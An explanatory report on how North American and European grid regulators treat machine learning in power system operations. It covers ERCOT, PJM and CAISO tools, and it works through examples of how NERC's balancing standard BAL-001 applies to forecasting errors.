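# How power grid and utility regulators treat machine learning in grid operations

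## How a power grid is run and who regulates it

Machine learning in grid operations means using software that has learned patterns from past data to help run an electric power system. System operators, the organisations that balance a power system and keep it within safe limits, already use it to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and to warn of problems. Some are testing it to advise their staff and to control equipment directly. Regulators in North America and Europe had older equipment in mind when they wrote most of the rules that apply to such software. How the law treats a tool therefore depends on what the tool does, whose grid it runs on and which body's rules cover it.

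### Balance, frequency and the loss of one element

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators, batteries and other sources must supply power at the moment customers use it. Any mismatch between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the continent's mandatory reliability standards. Its training text, *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), treats each interconnected grid as a single large machine whose generators all turn in step. Frequency is the speed of that machine, nominally 60 cycles per second (hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. Surplus generation speeds the machine up, and a shortage slows it down.

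When a large power station fails, the grid's frequency falls. In the first seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall by releasing some of its stored energy, and electric motors across the grid turn more slowly and draw less power. Governors, the speed controls on generators, detect the drop and raise output within milliseconds to seconds. A typical governor has a "droop" of 5%, meaning that a 5% frequency error, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, would call up the unit's whole capacity. A drop of 0.06 Hz therefore calls up 2% of capacity, or 10 MW from a 500 MW unit. Governors stop the fall, but the control centre has to bring frequency back to 60 Hz, which takes minutes. If frequency falls to a preset value in the meantime, relays cut off blocks of customers, some within a fraction of a second, to save the rest of the system.

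Grid failures can spread too fast for people to react, so control-room operators have to prepare for them in advance. The usual rule, called N-1, is that the grid must be able to lose any one large element (a line, a transformer, a generator) without overloading another. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW. If each is carrying 700 MW and one fails, the other has to carry all 1,400 MW. It then overheats or disconnects automatically, which shifts the power to the next line and starts a cascading blackout. The safe limit for the pair is therefore about 1,000 MW in total, so half the capacity is unused on an ordinary day. Unused capacity is expensive, which is one reason utilities are interested in software that predicts flows and limits more precisely.

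### The control-room cycle

A control room repeats the same loop all day, starting with measurements. A system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects readings of voltage, power flow and switch positions from across the grid, typically every two to six seconds, according to NERC. The readings arrive slightly out of sync, and a few are wrong.

A program called a state estimator then works out the condition of the grid that best fits all the readings at once. In its textbook form it looks for the state $x$, meaning the voltages at every point of the network, that minimises

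$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $z_i$ is a meter's reading, $h_i(x)$ is what that meter ought to show if the state were $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the meter's usual error. Accurate meters count for more, and a reading that fits badly with all the others stands out as suspect.

Software then uses the estimate to test how the grid would handle possible failures, which is called contingency analysis. It simulates the loss of one element at a time, often in hundreds or thousands of cases, and lists the losses that would overload other equipment or leave a voltage out of range. If it finds any, control-room operators change the power flows until the grid is secure again.

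Dispatch comes next: the choice of how much each generator should produce to meet forecast demand at least cost while respecting those limits. In the organised US markets software repeats this calculation about every five minutes. Between runs, automatic generation control makes small corrections every few seconds. Its guide is the area control error, which measures in megawatts how far one balancing area is from meeting its own obligations. Frequency alone cannot supply that number where several system operators share a grid, because it is the same for all of them. Leaving out small correction terms, the formula in NERC's text is

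$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S)$$

Here $NI_A$ and $NI_S$ are the actual and scheduled net flows out of the area, $F_A$ and $F_S$ are the actual and scheduled frequency, and $B$ is the area's "frequency bias", its agreed share of the work of steadying frequency (a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz). In NERC's example, an area with a bias of −50 has bought 300 MW but is drawing 310 MW, while frequency is 60.01 Hz, which is 0.01 Hz above schedule. The result is (−310 + 300) − 10 × (−50) × 0.01, or −5 MW. The area should be drawing 5 MW more than it bought, to help bring frequency down. It is drawing 10 MW more, so it should generate another 5 MW.

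Protection systems operate independently of this loop. When lightning strikes a line, relays at its ends detect the fault and open circuit breakers, usually in less than a tenth of a second, and control room operators find out only afterwards. Some grids also have remedial action schemes, which automatically trip or adjust equipment when predefined conditions occur, such as the loss of two particular lines during heavy exports.

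### Where machine learning fits

The most useful way to sort machine learning tools in this loop is by authority, meaning how much happens in response to a tool's output before a person steps in. Nearly all of the tools fall into one of four levels.

Forecasting models usually have the least direct control over the grid. A model predicts tomorrow's demand or the next hour's wind, and people and other programs use the prediction to plan. Errors cost money and use up reserves, but there is usually time to correct them. However, when a five-minute forecast feeds straight into dispatch software that automatically sends instructions to power stations, it changes generators' output without anyone having reviewed it.

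A model might warn operators about unusual readings, or rank the contingencies that most deserve a full simulation. The dangerous failure is when it gives no warning of a real problem. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working without anyone noticing, and for more than an hour the staff did not understand that they were losing lines. The blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people. That software did not use machine learning, but a machine learning alarm that missed a problem would leave operators just as unaware.

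A recommendation proposes an action, such as opening a switch or lowering a plant's output. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas system operator, describes models that improve forecasts and software that gives its operators real-time recommendations. Forecasts, warnings and recommendations are all decision support as long as a person decides. How well that person's approval works as a check depends on whether they have enough time and on-screen information to disagree.

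In closed-loop control, software acts on equipment without human approval. Grids have relied on this for decades, since governors, automatic generation control and protective relays are all closed loops. Designers wrote the rules these systems follow, so engineers can read the rules and predict what the systems will do. A learned controller would also act without approval, but engineers would know its behaviour mainly through testing.

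### Fixed and adaptive models

A machine learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train a model to forecast demand, engineers collect several years of records that pair the weather, hour and day of the week with the demand that followed. A training program makes a prediction for each record, measures the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, repeating this until the errors stop shrinking. The engineers then test the model on records they kept out of training.

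A fixed model keeps the same parameters after it enters service, so given the same inputs it computes the same forecast next year as it did on the day it was tested. An adaptive model's behaviour changes after it enters service. The utility may retrain it each month on fresh data, the vendor may send an update, or the software may keep adjusting its own parameters as readings come in (continuous learning). These differences matter to a regulator because monthly retraining happens on a known date and someone can test the new version before it goes live, while continuous learning may have no identifiable versions.

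A forecasting model can lose accuracy even if nobody changes it. As households install solar panels, midday demand on the grid falls, and a model trained on earlier years will predict too much demand. This loss of accuracy, called drift, happens when the grid or the weather no longer resembles the training data. Much of the regulatory difficulty comes from the utility's choice between keeping the model it tested as it becomes less accurate and running an updated model that differs from the one it tested.

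The problem has a partial precedent. The frequency bias $B$ in the area control error is also a parameter, representing how generators and customers respond to a change in frequency, and calculating it is an annual task in NERC's document. But $B is a single number with a physical meaning, so an engineer can quickly tell whether this year's value is plausible. That is harder with a neural network, which may have millions of parameters that have no meaning individually.

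### Who regulates what

In the United States, the law divides authority over the grid between federal and state regulators. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, wholesale power sales and the reliability of the bulk-power system (roughly, the large power stations and high-voltage lines). State utility commissions oversee local distribution and the prices that customers of monopoly utilities pay. A program that helps balance supply and demand across a region is therefore mainly under federal jurisdiction, while one that manages voltage on neighbourhood lines is mainly under state jurisdiction. A state commission may review either program if the utility wants its customers to pay for it.

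Reliability standards were voluntary until Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act in 2005, two years after the blackout. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) explains how the section works. FERC has certified NERC as the organisation that develops the standards. NERC drafts each standard and FERC reviews it. Once FERC approves a standard, either NERC, under FERC's oversight, or FERC itself can enforce it. FERC can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular subject by a deadline, but NERC still drafts it and the industry votes on it. Owners, operators and users of the bulk-power system must comply with the standards. A company that only sells one of them a forecasting model ordinarily does not have to comply, and the utility is responsible for the result.

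That July 2026 order concerned "computational loads". FERC was responding to grid disturbances in which data centres and similar sites had caused or contributed to instability. NERC (2026) invited comment until 18 September on three new draft standards, which deal with connecting such sites, exchanging operating data with them, and coordinating their protection equipment. The definition that NERC (2026) presented in August covers buildings that mainly house computing equipment, whether for AI training, cryptocurrency mining or ordinary software. According to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026), the rules would apply to loads of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). If FERC approves them,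 the standards will govern data centres as customers of the grid. They do not cover AI used to operate the grid, so a system operator takes on no duty under them by installing a machine learning forecaster.

The European Union relies on network codes and guidelines, which are EU regulations that bind companies in every member state directly. Associations of network operators do much of the drafting. The EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) reviews and revises the drafts, and the European Commission adopts them. National energy regulators do most of the enforcement. Each one supervises its country's system operator and approves what that operator may charge, and ACER can settle certain cross-border questions when the national regulators fail to agree. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, applies in addition to this energy law and, unlike it, places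 duties on the developer of an AI system as well as on its user.

Great Britain has a single energy regulator, Ofgem, whose work is split in the United States between FERC and the states. Ofgem regulates mainly through licences. Anyone who runs a transmission or distribution network needs a licence or an exemption, and the National Energy System Operator, which balances the grid, also holds a licence. The licences require their holders to follow technical codes, so breaching a code can also breach the licence, and Ofgem can fine the holder for that.

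These bodies use instruments that differ greatly in force. A mandatory standard, such as an approved NERC standard or an EU network code, applies to every organisation in a defined class, and breaking it can bring a penalty. A licence condition binds the holder of that licence, and the regulator can tailor it to one company's circumstances. A certificate is evidence from an authorised body that a device, person or organisation met stated requirements when it was checked. That evidence stays useful for years if the device is a relay with fixed settings, but an adaptive model may have changed since the check.

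Guidance is not binding. NERC's balancing text includes a disclaimer that it creates no obligations, and Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026) describes NERC's voluntary guidelines for large loads as a stopgap while NERC updates its official standards. But after an outage, or when a utility asks its customers to pay for a tool that failed, a commission may ask why the utility did not follow the guidance.

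## What machine learning does in control rooms today

Most of the machine learning that system operators use every day is for forecasting. Tools that warn operators or recommend actions are fewer and newer, and many are still being tested. Machine learning software that controls high-voltage equipment without a person's approval appears to exist only in research.

A tool's status matters as much as its task. Staff rely on the output of a production tool in their daily work. In a pilot, real users try the tool while the old process continues. A research prototype demonstrates an idea, usually on test data. Companies use these terms loosely, so a vendor can describe a tool as in production when its user calls it a pilot.

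### Forecasts

In one of the better documented examples, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, built two forecasting tools for its staff, and both were running by November 2024. One predicts how much energy the state's grid batteries hold, in total and individually. The other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads, which are big customers, such as cryptocurrency mines, that can cut their demand quickly.

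Both tools use past and current operating data, which software first checks for gaps and outliers. Seven models then make separate forecasts, and ERCOT uses the average. An eighth model, a neural network, adds a forecast for some kinds of extreme weather. The tools forecast the next two hours in five-minute steps, and the next day and week in hourly steps, with an update every hour. Staff review the results in an internal web tool for problems in the market before any action is taken.

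These are adaptive models in production. At the start of each day the software retrains them on the previous 240 hours of data. With only ten days of history, the models adjust quickly when customers change their habits, but models that have just learned from ten mild days have no recent example of an ice storm. ERCOT published the average errors of the system-wide forecasts for what it calls a typical week:

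| Forecast | All hours | 6 to 9 a.m. | 4 to 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy held in batteries | 6.23% (619 MWh) | 6.35% (631 MWh) | 4.32% (429 MWh) |
| Large flexible loads | 6.62% (185 MW) | 4.83% (135 MW) | 16.01% (449 MW) |

The load forecast is least accurate in the late afternoon and early evening, when the battery forecast is most accurate. Solar output falls in those hours and prices often rise, so flexible customers are deciding whether to switch off. An error of 449 MW is about the output of a medium-sized gas plant. ERCOT gives no figures for a simpler method over the same week, so the table doesn't show how much machine learning reduced the errors.

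ERCOT's paper cites improvements to ordinary forecasts of demand, wind and solar power as a reason to adopt machine learning, but the two tools above are the only forecasters it describes in detail as being in use. The potential uses it lists include predicting how customers respond to prices, when power stations will break down, and which weather patterns make demand, wind and solar forecasts unreliable.

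European evidence suggests that forecasting demand and renewable output is the most settled use of machine learning. *Unlocking the Potential of AI and Generative AI in European Smart Grids* (Cunha, Monti and colleagues, 2026), a position paper for the EU electricity network technology platform ETIP SNET, sorts applications by maturity on a nine-step scale. Only two reached the top step, which means a technology is proven in real operation. According to the trade outlet Enlit, those two are load (demand) forecasting and renewable energy forecasting. Companies are at different stages, though. Industrial News' *Poland's Enea Operator pilots AI for power grid load forecasts* describes a Polish distribution company that is only now introducing deep learning (neural networks with many layers) to forecast load.

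Many utilities buy forecasts instead of making their own. Amperon, a US company, has sold machine learning forecasts of weather, demand and prices since 2018. Its chief executive told Utility Dive, a trade publication, that its short-term model runs every hour and retrains continuously. A utility that relies on such a service uses a model that another company keeps changing.

A machine learning model can forecast well and still never enter service. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024), written by PJM employees, describes one such case. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. In 2019 it formed a machine learning team of volunteers, who did this work on top of their regular jobs. The team tried to improve the forecast of net interchange, the net power flowing between PJM and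 its neighbours. One model used XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The model forecast interchange at some borders exceptionally well, and the team planned to put it into production. But nobody was assigned to check and maintain it, so PJM ended the project. The paper's first lesson is that volunteers can make only limited progress with machine learning.

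### Warnings

A warning is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. PJM learned this from a project to monitor its market in financial transmission rights, contracts that protect traders against price differences between places on the grid. After one member defaulted and caused large losses, the team trained software to find unusual bids and display them to analysts. No dedicated staff watched the displays. Changes in the market's data then broke some of them, and the team had too few people to keep up with repairs. An unusual bid also didn't prove bad intent, and PJM had no procedure for following one up.

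In a second project, the team looked for unusual patterns in local demand. When a storm crossed the region, they could see the disruption move across the map but couldn't tell from it how to respond, and PJM dropped this project too. Walter and colleagues conclude that a team should decide at the start what it will do with the results.

ERCOT's price-checking project is more likely to pass that test, because a team already does the job. Its market validation staff look for errors in real-time prices. Most of these errors come from bad input data to the dispatch software. The present check uses fixed rules and is slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a replacement that combines statistical tests with machine learning. It reports faster diagnosis in early results, but gives no figure for how many errors the tool finds or misses. The paper lists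 the project under current uses, although it describes the tool as still in development.

A large disturbance can set off far more control room alarms than anyone can read. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that works with utilities, has a prototype for this problem called aLLarMa. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) explains that a user can ask in plain English for all voltage alarms, for example, or for "chattering" alarms, which keep switching on and off. The program searches the alarm records and network data, and a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to write text of its own) explains what it found. Users can choose a longer explanation for novices or a shorter one for experts. EPRI keeps the operating data separate from the language model, and a utility can run the whole program on its own computers without an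 internet connection.

EPRI claims in its slides that safeguards in the design "eliminate hallucinations", meaning false statements that a language model presents as fact, but the slides contain no test results to support this. EPRI also added basic suggested actions in 2026, so a user could receive a warning and a recommendation in the same window. A mistaken recommendation can do more direct harm than a badly worded explanation. Cunha and colleagues list alarm management among Europe's pilots and demonstrations too, along with real-time congestion management and circuit breaker monitoring.

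Outside the control room, US utilities have used similar pattern-finding software to study equipment and customers. Most of the examples in Utility Dive come from companies describing their own projects. Ameren Missouri hired a vendor, Bidgely, to analyse electric car charging by 10,000 customers. Bidgely identified 73 whose charging, if better managed, would let the utility avoid or postpone expensive grid upgrades. NV Energy commissioned a similar study of 100,000 charger owners to see which neighbourhoods would need investment first. Other software ranks wildfire risks along power lines. Planners and maintenance crews act on these results over weeks or months, so they have time to notice a mistake.

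### Recommendations

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) offers the fullest public account of generative AI in grid operations. Its tool, Genie, helps staff review outage requests. Before a company takes a line or generator out of service for repairs, CAISO must check that the rest of the grid can run reliably without it. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that CAISO, as the overseer of reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 generator outage requests and 200 transmission outage requests each day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing one day's outages takes roughly 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro is a senior vice president at Open Access Technology International (OATI), the company that built Genie.

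Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that the work began with several months of interviews with more than 200 CAISO staff. OATI then adapted its models to CAISO's past outages, operating procedures and technical vocabulary, and made up test cases to check them. It divided the job among "agents", programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. One agent picks out important words in a request and its free-text notes, and flags discrepancies. Another finds similar outages in the records. A third writes nightly summaries for the reviewers. In July 2025, CAISO's operators were testing four agents one at a time to find errors before connecting the agents to each other.

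At the end of 2025, CAISO's chief executive, Mainzer (2025), still called Genie a pilot in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*. Khuhro's account of a 2026 conference panel, where a CAISO representative presented the work, describes Genie as live in production. Both could be true, since the statements were made months apart, but the later one comes from the vendor.

Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes each night. It checks how each outage appears in the grid model, how it might affect the market and how it compares with past outages. The results are ready when staff start work. Staff can also ask a chatbot about procedures and see the sources for its answers, and they make the final decision on every outage.

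The eight minutes is computer running time, while the 40 hours is human work, and people still review the requests after the software has run. During the pilot, CAISO chose total review time as its first measure of success and set out to establish a baseline. Khuhro's article does not give the reduction in that total or an error rate, which matters more for reliability. If the nightly report flags 20 requests out of 500, for example, reviewers will probably study those 20 closely and give the other 480 less attention than before. A dangerous outage that the software failed to flag could then get a weaker check than it would have had without the software. When asked about missed events, the panel recommended comparing AI results with those of established methods, testing each use separately and keeping people as a second line of defence.

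PJM has considered using machine learning for a higher-stakes recommendation, which lines to disconnect when demand must be cut in an emergency. During a severe windstorm in 2022, it ordered the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers in advance because further equipment failures could have set off a cascade. PJM's tools and procedures suited a single possible failure overloading a single piece of equipment, but 16 transmission elements were out of service, 10 possible further failures posed a threat, and several limits were at risk at once. PJM staff later developed a method that calculates how much demand to cut to relieve all the limits together. A machine learning algorithm that groups similar data points then proposes alternative sets of local lines to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but in an internal discussion PJM staff suggested that an operator would still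 have to verify any plan before sending it to a utility.

In another case, PJM left the whole decision with people. Its staff read outage tickets to work out whether a job will bring new transmission equipment into service, which is slow and prone to error. Researchers trained models to sort the tickets. Training was difficult because few tickets involve new equipment, so a model that labeled every ticket "no" would be right most of the time but useless. XGBoost had the best balance of false alarms and misses. However, each company writes its tickets differently, so the text had to be prepared separately for each one. PJM judged the process too complex for production and worried that the differences could bias the results against some companies.

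Walter and colleagues conclude from both cases that AI does not remove the need for human judgment. Their last lesson is to consider starting with small tools that save staff time, such as a chatbot that searches PJM's public manuals and market rules. After several months of trials, PJM called the chatbot imperfect but potentially a large help. A wrong answer can still mislead someone, but the user can check it against the manual.

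Research prototypes go further. EPRI's Raphson is an assistant for engineers who study how a grid would behave under different conditions. An engineer describes the objective, and Raphson drafts a work plan for approval. A group of agents then sets up the simulations, fixes basic problems with the grid model and writes a report. Raphson also stores lessons about assets, projects and methods, and checks whether new ones contradict old ones. Its behaviour can therefore change with use even if nobody retrains its language model.

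The National Renewable Energy Laboratory has a prototype for control rooms called eGridGPT (Electric Grid Generative Pretrained Transformer). Engineers at another US government laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), are trying to make advice from language models easier to trust. According to Khuhro, their language model uses conventional engineering software to calculate power flows instead of calculating them itself, and runs the contingency analysis again with its recommended action included. That would catch a recommendation that overloads a line, provided the grid data are current and correct. The PNNL team has also found that language models invent categories of data and sometimes ignore instructions.

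### Closed-loop control

Researchers who want software to control a grid often use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Mistakes made while learning would be unacceptable on a live power system, so the program has to train in a simulator. It may later face a real emergency that the simulator did not represent well. One such research project, included in a list of terms from PNNL, is HADREC (High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control).

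A table in ERCOT's paper lists frequency control, voltage control and blackout recovery as possible uses of reinforcement learning across the industry. A separate table of potential uses at ERCOT includes no learned controller. The closest entry would speed up the calculation that finds a low-cost, secure dispatch, so that staff could study more cases in real time.

On local networks, the company Utilidata comes closer to learned voltage control by putting software and a processor into smart meters, where they read electrical data 32,000 times a second. A demonstration study by the University of Michigan and Utilidata found that utilities could use this system to steady voltage quickly when car charging disturbs it. Utilidata's vice president for products told Utility Dive that utilities cannot yet use such software's suggestions because they lack the necessary technology and communications.

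Protective relays already act without human approval, and EPRI is experimenting with AI to check them. Its trials use simulations to screen a wide area for relays that operate incorrectly, then test each part of those relays and tabulate passes and failures. The planned protection agent would also update relay settings. An engineer would have time to review its output, so it would usually be classified as decision support. But once a utility loads a setting into a relay, the relay may apply it years later, in a fraction of a second and without further review. If the engineer approved a bad setting, the mistake would take effect in a closed loop, even though the AI that suggested it never acted on the grid directly.

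People also do not review a five-minute forecast that goes directly into dispatch software. PJM staff presented five-minute machine learning forecasts of demand in 2023, and the 2024 paper describes PJM's work on load forecasting as ongoing analysis.

### Keeping a model in service

PJM's abandoned projects had problems that better algorithms would not have solved. Walter and colleagues identify five needs that a company should meet before it commits to AI: skilled staff, a clear purpose, good data, continuing maintenance and security. ERCOT reports similar difficulties. It has traditionally hired people for their knowledge of power systems, and few of them are ready to build machine learning tools. Much of its data is incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access.

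In 2023, PJM responded to the skills shortage with an online academy open to all employees. By the time of the paper, more than 333 people had spent nearly 4,000 hours on it, or about 12 hours each. That much training can teach someone to question a chart, but it is hardly enough to teach them to maintain a neural network. To improve its data, PJM created a team to oversee quality and decided who is responsible for what.

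Maintenance is the need most relevant to regulation because it is where drift appears. Walter and colleagues give the example of the pandemic, when restrictions between March and May 2020 changed how people used electricity and weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4%. Gradual drift is harder to notice than a shock of that size because accuracy declines a little at a time, with no obvious point at which to retrain the model or switch to a backup. Automatic alarms help only if someone is free to respond.

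Security limits which machine learning tools a system operator can buy. PJM, for example, holds confidential data about critical equipment and can use only vendors that show they would protect it. Machine learning tools can also fail in new ways. An attacker who corrupted the training data could make a model less accurate without touching the rest of the control room's software. Staff might struggle to explain a strange result, because the rule that produced it isn't written in the code.

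Khuhro likewise reports from the California project that getting a model 80% of the way to being useful is the easy part, and that most of the work lies in the last 20%. The panel also opposed letting a model update itself blindly from live grid data, because control rooms need results they can reproduce and validate.

### How many operators use it

Surveys are less precise than the individual cases. NERC's September 2024 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Real-Time System Operations*, includes advice for operators on adopting these tools. ERCOT cites it as finding that adoption across the industry ranges from minimal to full integration. The paper predates California's pilot and the prototypes that EPRI showed in 2026, so it is a poor guide to the use of language models now.

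The European Commission's Joint Research Centre collected data from European distribution system operators, the companies that run local networks. Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025) used the data in a report giving a first overview of how these companies were applying the EU AI Act. More than 60% of the operators already used AI in core grid operations, and nearly 90% knew about the Act, according to *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*, ATA Insights' announcement of a webinar with three of the report's authors.

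The 60% is a share of companies, so one with a single forecasting model counts the same as one with twenty. It covers local networks but not the transmission control rooms that balance whole countries, and it does not distinguish tools that advise from tools that act. For transmission, ENTSO-E's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a page from the association of European transmission operators, lists applications such as predicting grid losses, inspecting equipment from images, checking data quality and searching technical documents, but the list does not show how many members use each one.

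*A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Marot, 2024) reports a survey of 110 experts on where machine learning could improve the tools for planning and running grids. It concludes that system operators need to change how they organise research and development if they want to move faster while keeping testing thorough and safe. The survey measures expert opinion about what is possible, so a regulator could not use it to estimate how many models are in service.

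### Self-reports and the incident record

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that built or bought the tools. Their accounts are reliable evidence that a tool exists, what data it takes in and who sees the output, but weaker evidence that it works better than what it replaced. For instance, Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that its software improved price forecasts by 20% over human forecasters. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing which forecasters, market and measure of error it refers to.

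Before-and-after figures have a similar weakness. Avista, a utility in the north-western United States, reported 27% fewer service calls about high bills within a year of adopting software that shows which appliances caused a high bill. The software may well have caused the drop, since staff could answer questions that used to require a visit, but a mild winter or a change in prices could also have reduced complaints, and the published figure does not separate these causes. PJM's paper is more persuasive because it reports failures that the company had no commercial reason to advertise.

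None of the accounts from ERCOT, PJM, CAISO, OATI or EPRI describes a grid incident caused by a machine learning tool. This is mildly reassuring, but a tool's role in an incident could be hard to detect. Most of the tools only advise operators, so investigators might record a bad recommendation as an operator's mistake. A bad forecast would show up as a shortage of reserves, which can happen with any forecasting method. A missed warning would be even harder to trace, because the control room's records would show nothing unusual.

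To connect a disturbance to a model, investigators would need to know which version was running, what data it received, what it displayed and what the operator did next. Because ERCOT's battery forecast model changes every morning, they would need a saved copy of each day's model, or at least the data and settings to rebuild it.

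## Reliability standards for operating the grid

NERC's operating standards contain little about software. Each one names a type of organisation and sets a result it must achieve or a task it must carry out, and the organisation chooses its own tools. A system operator that uses a neural network to help balance its area has the same duties as one that uses a spreadsheet, so nobody has to decide whether a program counts as AI before applying the standards. The drawback is that regulators usually learn of a poor model only after it has affected the grid.

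### The organisation responsible

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, assigns duties by role for running high-voltage networks in real time. A balancing authority matches supply and demand in its area, a transmission operator runs the lines and substations, and a reliability coordinator oversees a wider region. One company can hold several of these roles, as ERCOT does in Texas. Each balancing authority and transmission operator must "act to maintain the reliability" of its area, directly or by instructing others. This requirement has no exception for companies that act on bad recommendations from software.

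Under the rules on instructions, a program's recommendation becomes binding on others once a control-room operator issues it as a formal instruction, so a lot depends on the operator's judgment. Suppose a program advises cutting a power station's output by 300 MW to relieve a line, and the operator instructs the station to do so. The station must comply unless it physically cannot, or unless complying would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Doubt about the program's reasoning is not a ground for refusal.

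### The balancing standard

FERC approved the balancing standard BAL-001-2 in April 2015. FERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015) gives its aim as keeping frequency within narrow bounds around the scheduled value. The standard has two requirements, and both rest on the area control error. With its meter correction included, the formula is

$$ACE = (NI_A - NI_S) - 10B(F_A - F_S) - I_{ME}$$

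The first term compares actual with scheduled flows, and the second adjusts for frequency. The last, $I_{ME}$, corrects for errors in the meters on the lines between areas. Staff can find these errors by comparing the running readings with the hourly energy totals. $I_{ME}$ is zero in the examples here.

Under the second requirement in NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, an area's error may not stay beyond a certain limit for more than 30 minutes in a row. The limit depends on frequency. When frequency is below schedule, the limit on a shortage is

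$$L = -10B(F_T - F_S) \times \frac{F_T - F_S}{F_A - F_S}$$

where $F_T$ is a trigger frequency. NERC sets it at three times a fixed bound below schedule. The bound for the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, is 0.018 Hz, so the trigger is 59.946 Hz. The further frequency falls, the smaller the shortage an area may run.

In a hypothetical example, an eastern area has a bias $B$ of −200 MW per 0.1 Hz. Its forecasting model underpredicts early-evening demand by 200 MW, so the area schedules too little generation, and it has no fast reserves left to fill the gap. Frequency across the interconnection is 59.98 Hz, mostly because of events elsewhere, since a 200 MW shortage would lower the frequency of a grid that size by only about 0.01 Hz.

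Governors and motors inside the area respond to the low frequency. If their response matches the bias exactly, they make up 40 MW, and the area draws the other 160 MW from its neighbours. The area control error is then −160 − 40, or −200 MW. At 59.97 Hz the local response is 60 MW and the extra imports are 140 MW, so the error is again −200 MW. The formula is meant to work this way, because it separates the area's own shortage from everyone else's. The limit, however, has moved:

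| Frequency | Limit on a shortage | An error of −200 MW is |
|---|---|---|
| 60.00 Hz or above | none | allowed |
| 59.99 Hz | −583.2 MW | within the limit |
| 59.98 Hz | −291.6 MW | within the limit |
| 59.97 Hz | −194.4 MW | outside the limit |
| 59.96 Hz | −145.8 MW | outside the limit |

The same forecasting mistake is within the allowed limit when grid frequency is 59.98 Hz but exceeds it at 59.97 Hz. NERC averages the error over each clock minute, and an area violates the standard only if the average stays outside the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. If staff buy power or start a plant and get back inside the limit after 25 minutes, the area has complied. At 31 minutes the violation is at the lowest of four severity levels, and after 75 minutes it reaches the highest. One minute back inside the limit restarts the count, so two 29-minute spells outside it, separated by one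 minute inside, are not a violation.

The rule is simpler in Texas because one balancing authority covers the whole interconnected grid. Its links to other grids carry controlled amounts of power, so a shortage lowers frequency instead of drawing extra imports. The bound there is 0.030 Hz, and the two formulas reduce to a single requirement that frequency must not stay below 59.91 Hz for more than half an hour. ERCOT's late-afternoon error of 449 MW in forecasting flexible loads would count under this requirement only if it helped keep frequency that low for that long.

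### How much a balancing score reveals about a model

An auditor applying BAL-001 does not need to understand the forecasting model. If a balancing area was outside its limit for 40 minutes, its operator cannot defend itself by showing that the model passed its tests or that a vendor supplied it. The standard applies the same way to fixed and adaptive models, so ERCOT can retrain its forecasting models every morning without asking NERC, and the limit does not change. Operators therefore have a good reason to test their own tools, and NERC does not have to approve thousands of model versions.

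But balancing scores are a poor early warning of bad forecasts. If the area in the example has 200 MW of fast reserves, automatic generation control will use them within minutes to bring the balancing error back towards zero. The area's compliance data will then look normal, even though the forecast is no better and fewer reserves are left for the next failure. Customers pay for the reserves, and the records kept under the standard do not show why the area needed them.

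Nor does the other requirement, which looks at a full year, expose the problem reliably. For each minute, the area divides its control error by $-10B$ and multiplies the result by the frequency error. It averages these products over 12 months and calculates

$$CPS1 = \left(2 - \frac{\text{12-month average}}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \times 100\%$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the 0.018 Hz bound. The score must be at least 100%. An area in perfect balance scores 200%.

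In the example at 59.98 Hz, the product is (−200 ÷ 2,000) × (−0.02), or 0.002. Dividing this by 0.018 squared gives about 6.2, which is bad for a single minute. If the model makes this mistake for one hour every evening and the area is otherwise perfectly balanced, the yearly average of that ratio is 0.26 and the score is 174%. The area could be short by 200 MW for nearly four hours a day, always at 59.98 Hz, before it failed. Real areas have a smaller margin because they are never perfectly balanced the rest of the time, but an area with a daily forecasting failure can still pass both tests. If frequency were 60.02 Hz, the same shortage would raise the area's score, because it would pull frequency back towards 60.

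Drift is a likely way for this to happen, because a model's errors may grow by only a few megawatts a month. Comparing forecast demand with actual demand would show the trend long before the yearly score did, but BAL-001 does not require that comparison. Neither BAL-001 nor NERC's *Balancing Authority Control* standard, BAL-005-1, sets an accuracy requirement for demand forecasts, although BAL-005-1 requires frequency meters to be accurate to 0.001 Hz and available 99.95% of the year.

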